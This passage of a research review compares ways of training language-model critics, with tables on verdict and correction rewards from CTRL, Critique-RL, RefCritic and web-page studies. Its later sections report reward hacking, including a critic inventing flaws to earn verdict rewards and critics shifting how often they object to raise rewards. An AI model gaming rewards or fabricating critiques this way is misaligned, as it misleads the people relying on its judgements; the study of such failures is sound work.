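| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8B to 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

When a larger reviser received the same critiques, adherence rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the gain rose by 0.31 to 0.56. Both increases were larger than those from any change of critic. Some of the extra gain may not be due to the critiques, because a larger model can also improve an answer more without them.

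Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's rating alone doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be to a given reviser. Their table only partly supports this. The ratings rose by a third of a point at most, so large gains would have been surprising. The two changes that raised the ratings most also raised the gains most, which suggests that the ratings carry some information about usefulness.

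A better critique can be harder for the reviser to use. In one reported example, two critics commented on a martial-arts story, and Qwen3-8B revised it. The 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser made only scattered changes, and adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique.

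Kim and colleagues chose this example because it shows the problem, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is. The 32B reviser benefited least from the more ambitious critiques, even though it is better at carrying them out, which suggests that this problem isn't the main reason for the small gains.

### Whether results carry over to another reviser

The clearest test of fit between critic and reviser comes from the same paper. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B as critics, each with a different reviser, and then used all three with Qwen3-8B as the reviser. As in their comparison of rewards, they then trained the reviser on the revisions and measured how much its direct answers improved, on a 100-point scale:

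| Reviser used to train the critic | Improvement of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |

The matched critic did best, but the other two achieved 63% and 76% of its improvement. Most of what a critic learns with one reviser therefore seems useful with another, at least when the revisions serve as training data.

The results follow the order of the revisers' sizes, so training with a stronger reviser may produce a better critic whether or not that reviser matches the model that later uses the critiques. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test each of the three critics with each of the three revisers. If matching is what matters, the critic trained with Llama 3.2 3B should be the best one for Llama 3.2 3B.

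*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent that is also improving. The critic's advantage over a plain retry was larger late in training. The critic may have adapted to the agent, or it may just have improved with practice.

Xie and colleagues trained a critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, and on average it beat two untrained critics with both revisers. On one of the three programming tests, however, the ranking of the three critics reversed completely when the reviser changed, although the gaps between them were only one or two points.

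Before that training, Xie and colleagues also paired three sizes of critic, all of which could see test results, with three sizes of reviser. With the 7B reviser, the 14B critic raised the number of solved problems by 22% and the 32B critic lowered it by 11%. With the 32B reviser, the 14B critic raised it by 30% and the 32B critic raised it by 50%. The ranking of the two critics reversed, but the percentages are consistent with only about ten solved problems per reviser, so the 11% drop may be a single problem.

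Large differences between critics seem more likely to hold when the reviser changes. In CriticEval's small experiment, where human-checked critiques were far ahead, the ranking was the same with both revisers. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the best critic came first with all three revisers on both mathematics and TheoremQA. The critic that came second on TheoremQA with the 7B reviser came last with the other two revisers, but the lower three critics were within about one point of each other each time.

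### Choosing revisers and tasks

Benchmarks should name the reviser along with the correction score. Using several revisers of different strengths also helps, if the benchmark reports each one's scores separately. An average over weak, medium and strong revisers would hide that only one reviser's results distinguish the critics.

Researchers can check in advance whether a reviser is suitable by running it once without critiques and once with the best critiques available, such as those from experts. If the two scores are close, the reviser leaves little room for critics' scores to differ, and the benchmark needs a different reviser or different tasks.

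The initial answers must also contain errors to fix. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 116 programs and 106 passed, so even a perfect reviewer could have raised the pass rate by only 8.6 percentage points. When Claude reviewed and rewrote its own programs, it fixed three and broke three.

Strong revisers can still be useful if the critique contains information they lack. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in proposed changes to ten software projects. Three Claude models tried to fix them, either alone or with reports from an automatic checker that Wynter's company sells. Alone, the models repaired 14 or 15 out of 15 defects that were visible in the code. Other defects broke rules about the project's structure that weren't visible in the code. The models fixed these in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with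 the checker.

Across all defects, the share of successful repairs rose by 43 to 48 percentage points for every model, including the strongest. The checker also warned the models when they deleted a new file instead of fixing it, so the reports may not explain the whole increase. A task like this also gives a higher score to a critic that has information about the project's rules, which is different from being good at finding mistakes in reasoning.

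Benchmark designers could instead keep only the questions that a particular reviser gets wrong without help. Critiques can then make a bigger difference to the score, but the benchmark becomes even more closely tied to that reviser. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues found that different models get stuck on different questions, so questions that are hard for one reviser may be easy for another.

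## Training critics on verdicts, on corrections, and on both

In 2023, RL4F and Retroformer trained models to write feedback by rewarding them for how well another model performed after receiving it. Later studies also trained critics to give correct verdicts, and some tested both kinds of critic on verdict accuracy and on the other model's performance. Their results show how much improvement on one measure carries over to the other.

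### Rewarding critiques for passing programs

Xie and colleagues trained a model to critique computer programs, using a method they call CTRL. Qwen2.5-Coder, whose weights stayed fixed, wrote and revised the programs, and the critic started as a copy of the same model. Unit tests verified the programs, whereas the RCO and TAISCORE rewards described earlier depend on a model's judgement.

In the first stage, the critic learned from example critiques it had written with the help of hints. The researchers ran each initial program and based the hint on the result. If the program passed, the hint was to give brief praise. If it failed every test, the hint was to start again. If it failed only some, the hint gave an input, the expected output and the actual output. The critic then learned to produce the same critiques without the hints.

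The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. For each initial program:

1. The critic writes eight critiques.
2. The reviser writes a new program from each critique.
3. A critique earns 1 if its program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training method compares each reward with the others in the group.

The comparison uses this formula:

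advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight critiques succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. The critic then becomes more likely to write critiques like the two that succeeded. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

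This comparison removes some undeserved credit. If the reviser would have fixed the program regardless of the critique, all eight critiques earn the same reward and none has an advantage. But the comparison doesn't address answer leakage. The critic is prompted not to provide direct solutions, yet a critique that provides one still earns 1 if the revised program passes.

### Similar verdict scores, different corrections

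Xie and colleagues tested their critics on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Their percentages fit a total of 825 programs, of which 65 passed before revision:

| Critic | Verdict F1 | Programs repaired | Programs damaged | Passing after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.19 | 19 | 15 | 69 (8.36%) |
| After the supervised stage | 68.55 | 29 | 25 | 69 (8.36%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.10 | 39 | 7 | 97 (11.76%) |

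The supervised stage raised the verdict F1 by more than seven points but did not change the correction score. Reinforcement learning barely changed the F1 but led to 28 more passing programs. Ten of these came from extra repairs, as the repair rate rose from 3.8% to 5.1%, and 18 came from less damage, as the damage rate fell from 38% to 11%.

This looks like strong evidence that verdict scores miss what makes a critique useful. However, the similar F1 scores hide a large difference in the verdicts themselves. Each one averages an F1 for passing programs and an F1 for failing programs, which the paper also reports separately, apparently with the labels swapped. It is possible to work back from these to the approximate verdicts:

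| Critic | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43 of 65 | 143 of 760 |
| After the supervised stage | 24 of 65 | 27 of 760 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41 of 65 | 76 of 760 |

The supervised critic judged nearly every program wrong. About 92% of its verdicts were right, but only because 92% of the programs were wrong. The critic trained with reinforcement learning was right less often, about 88% of the time, but it recognized far more of the correct programs. One could have predicted much of the difference in damage from the verdicts on correct programs alone.

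The objections also became less harmful. Assuming the reviser left approved programs alone, it broke 25 of the 41 correct programs the supervised critic objected to, but only 7 of the 24 the final critic objected to.

Xie and colleagues also let the untrained critic see the test results before it wrote its critiques. This also led to 97 passing programs, so reinforcement learning improved the critic about as much as seeing the test results did. With the test results but no critique, only 74 programs passed.

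### GPT-4o as the reviser

As mentioned earlier, this critic also helped a stronger reviser, GPT-4o. These are the shares of programs that passed after one revision by GPT-4o:

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | MBPP+ (basic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
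| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with CTRL | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic was the only one that clearly helped. GPT-4o reached 25.5% after five rounds of the trained critic's critiques, compared with 20.6% after five rounds of its own. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic did worse than its untrained version. Across the three tests, the trained critic's average lead over GPT-4o's own critiques was only 0.35 points after one round and 1.7 points after five.

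### Cautious critics and eager critics

Xi and colleagues found that rewards based on corrections can teach a critic to object too rarely or too often. They trained Qwen2.5-3B as a critic on grade-school mathematics and tried three rewards:

| Initial answer and revision | Reward 1: final correctness | Reward 2: change in correctness | Reward 3: extra weight on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
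| Right both times | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL uses the first reward. With either of the first two, the critic became too cautious. The damage rate fell, but the repair rate hardly improved. With the third, the critic became too eager to demand changes, so the repair rate rose but the damage rate stayed high. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts got better on one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse on the other.

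It makes sense that the first two rewards, the correction score and the gain, had similar effects. For any initial answer, they differ by a constant, so a training method that compares critiques of the same answer ranks those critiques in the same order under either reward.

The third reward gives the critic more reason to object. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right. If it objects, the reviser has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong answer and a 20% chance of damaging a right one. On average, objecting produces 0.04 repairs (0.2 × 0.2) and 0.16 cases of damage (0.8 × 0.2). Under the first two rewards, the critic does better by approving the answer. The third subtracts only 0.2 for each case of damage, so the expected loss is 0.032 and the critic does better by objecting.

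In both cases, the critic can raise its reward just by changing how often it objects, without giving better advice or learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Something similar may have happened in CTRL. The critic trained with reinforcement learning approved more correct programs than the supervised critic did, but also nearly three times as many wrong ones.

### Verdicts first, then corrections

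To avoid these extremes, Xi and colleagues developed a two-stage method called Critique-RL. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the reviser doesn't need to run. In the second stage, the critic gets a reward for a correct revision plus a smaller one for a right verdict. A penalty also discourages it from drifting far from the critic produced by the first stage. The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.

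They compared the method with simpler ones on MATH, using the same 3B model. The reviser got 36.9% right before any critique:

| Training after the supervised stage | Correct revisions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Verdict reward | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Correction reward (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict reward, then correction reward | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both rewards from the start | 47.6% | 79.7% |
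| Verdict reward, then both (Critique-RL) | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The CTRL row comes from the paper's own rerun of that method on mathematics. Verdict training and correction training differ by only about 12 problems out of 5,000 on correct revisions, but verdict training is more than nine points ahead on verdicts. A developer who could use only one reward would do better with the verdict reward here, especially as it requires fewer resources.

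Even so, verdict training raised the verdict score by 12 points and the correction score by less than two. The gap was wider on TheoremQA, where the Critique-RL critic gave the right verdict 51% of the time, more than twice as often as the others, but all four critics led to similar gains with the DeepSeek reviser.

Using both rewards gave the best result on MATH, but part of the advantage may come from longer training. Critique-RL trains for 500 steps in each stage, and repeating both stages raised correct revisions to 51.0% and correct verdicts to 86.5%. The version that uses both rewards from the start is probably a fairer comparison with CTRL because it skips the first stage. It still beats CTRL by 1.5 points on corrections and 10 on verdicts.

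Xi and colleagues then had a verifier supply the verdict, so the critic only had to give advice on answers known to be wrong. Results improved for all the critics, and Critique-RL still came first, so its lead doesn't come only from better verdicts. The researchers conclude that learning to judge answers also made the advice more helpful, but the test can't establish this because Critique-RL also trains on corrections. It would have been better to test a critic trained only in the first stage. In one of the paper's examples, a first-stage critic detects the error but suggests a poor fix, while the second-stage critic suggests a good one.

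### RefCritic

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report an even larger gap between the two scores after supervised training. (This is not the Tang who led RealCritic.) They trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques that had the right verdict and tested it on AIME 2025 competition problems. Right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but correct revisions rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. With a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, right verdicts rose from 71.5% to 78.9% and correct revisions fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

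When Tang and colleagues read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed reasoning, and suggestions that were vague or only restated the problem. The 80.6% score may also be less impressive because only 14.4% of Qwen's initial answers were right. If the test kept that mix, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 86%.

They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

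| Initial answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Correct" | 1 |
| Correct | "Wrong" | 0 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1 + the share of eight revisions that are correct |

A critic that approves a wrong answer gets no reward, even if the reviser could have fixed the answer anyway. The reviser changes only the answers that the critic rejects, so it can make a correct answer wrong only if the critic wrongly rejected it, which the verdict part of the reward already discourages.

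To save computing, they trained with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then with both rewards for 300. For Qwen, they also trained a version on verdicts for the full 900 steps, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in Critique-RL:

| Test | Before critique | Verdict reward only | Verdict reward, then both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.7% | 21.7% | 23.0% |
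| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 53.6% | 55.7% |

Rewarding corrections helped on all three tests, but the critic trained only on verdicts achieved 76% to 86% of the full improvement. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so the differences in scores on them are uncertain. With the stronger reasoning model, adding the correction reward raised one result by 1.2 points and lowered the other two by 0.7 and 0.1.

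Verdict training did little for revisions when the model learned from examples, but a lot when it learned by reinforcement. One likely reason is that the critic began to reason at greater length. Qwen's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, which gave it more room to find the actual mistake, but also to solve the problem on its own. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that seemed to leak the answer from the supervised data, but the reward used in reinforcement learning does not penalize leaks.

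### Corrections as a filter

The RealCritic team used SCRIT to train Qwen2.5-72B on critiques that had led to valid corrections. Tang and colleagues had the model itself judge whether each correction was fully correct. About 51% of 665,000 cases passed, and they trained on 170,000 of them.

In a smaller test with 10,000 critiques, removing the filter lowered correct revisions from 56.8% to 56.0%. On tests that also require the model to find the first mistake, its F1 fell more, from 40.2 to 37.2. So the filter, though based on corrections, helped more with finding errors than with correcting them. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing critiques that approve every step and then suddenly reject the final answer.

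The filter also favors easy problems. It passed 91.8% of cases on grade-school questions but only 27.1% on olympiad problems, so the critic gets less practice with the mistakes that are hardest to explain. The CTRL reward has a similar weakness, since it provides no training signal when every critique of a program fails.

### Web pages

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared verdict and correction rewards for generating interactive web pages. A single model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote, critiqued and revised each page, and automated browser tests then checked it. In one example, a poll showed its results before the user had voted, and the critic correctly pointed to the missing check in the code.

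The critic sees the code and the requirements, but not the test results, and gives a verdict on each requirement. Its verdict reward is:

verdict reward = accuracy on failed requirements + accuracy on satisfied requirements − 1

If a page has both met and failed requirements, a critic that calls every requirement failed gets 0. CTRL's supervised critic would have done poorly under such a formula. The correction reward is the average score of three revised pages minus the original page's score.

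Meng and colleagues trained four versions of the model that differed only in the critic's reward. WebRise and WebGen-Bench both score pages out of 100:

| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Corrections | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
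| Verdicts, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Training critics with the verdict reward leads to better revised pages than training with the correction reward on WebRise, but worse ones on WebGen-Bench. Training with the verdict reward first and then with both rewards leads to the best revised pages in both cases. This matches the results of Critique-RL.

Revision added the most with the correction reward alone, 3.7 points on WebRise and 11.9 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 with the staged reward. The staged version still finished first because its first pages were better. All three roles share one model, so changing the critic's reward can also change how the model writes pages. Weaker first pages also leave more for revision to fix. The comparison therefore can't show whether the reward that produced the best system also produced the best critic.

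Another test by Meng and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the critic improved. They paired critics from three points in training with page writers from the same three points, and each writer revised its own pages. For every writer, the revised pages were better when the critic came from later in training.

They also adapted Critique-RL to web pages, with a fixed reviser. Training the critic raised the score from 32.8 to 33.8 on WebRise but lowered it from 31.1 to 28.5 on WebGen-Bench. Training on verdicts first therefore doesn't guarantee better corrections on every kind of task.

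### What happens when a score becomes a target

Training a model on a measure is a hard test of that measure, because the model may find ways to raise its score without improving at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. One way to detect it is to check whether the trained critics also improve on measures not used in their training.

Some critics also do well on tasks they weren't trained for. CTRL trained its critic on single revisions by one model, but the critiques also helped GPT-4o and worked over several rounds of revision. RefCritic never learned from labels that mark where a mistake is, but its Qwen critic scored 68.0 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model. RefCritic rewarded both correct verdicts and critiques that led to correct revisions, so the improvement may come mainly from the verdict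 reward.

Xi and colleagues also checked whether successful critiques deserved their rewards. They gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it grade 600 critiques from Critique-RL that had led to a repair. It graded 96.2% as having the right verdict and 93.3% as high quality. The sample contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many good critiques went unrewarded because the reviser failed to use them.

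The clearest example of a reward that critics could exploit is one for verdicts. As described earlier, the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2 could earn full marks for a correct grade while inventing the flaws. There is weaker evidence that critics can exploit rewards for corrections. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* that rewarding only final answers invites reward hacking, because a model can reach a right answer after a bad critique or a wrong answer after a good one. Their reward for each critique is the share of its revisions that are correct, minus 1 if their rules detect a made-up claim.

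When Bao and colleagues removed the reward for critiques, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. This shows that rewarding critiques helped, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevented any hacking.

Their results also show that the gain from revision can look larger because the first answers are worse. After their training, revision raised Qwen's accuracy by 5.3 points, while it lowered the accuracy of a supervised version by 1.3. But their model's first answers were right only 71.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the supervised version. That accounts for 2.6 points of the 6.6-point difference in gain. The reward doesn't favor worse first answers, so they were probably a side effect of the training and not a strategy the model learned.

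CTRL's critic also led to larger rewrites than the untrained critic did, and on LiveCodeBench 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the initial ones. This may happen when the critic recommends a slower method. In one case, the initial program used a fast method to count certain strings but counted some of them twice. The critic told the reviser to check every possible string with nested loops, which avoids the double counting but takes much longer on large inputs. The correction score still went up because more programs passed overall, but anyone who needs fast programs might have preferred a critique that fixed the double counting and kept the fast method.
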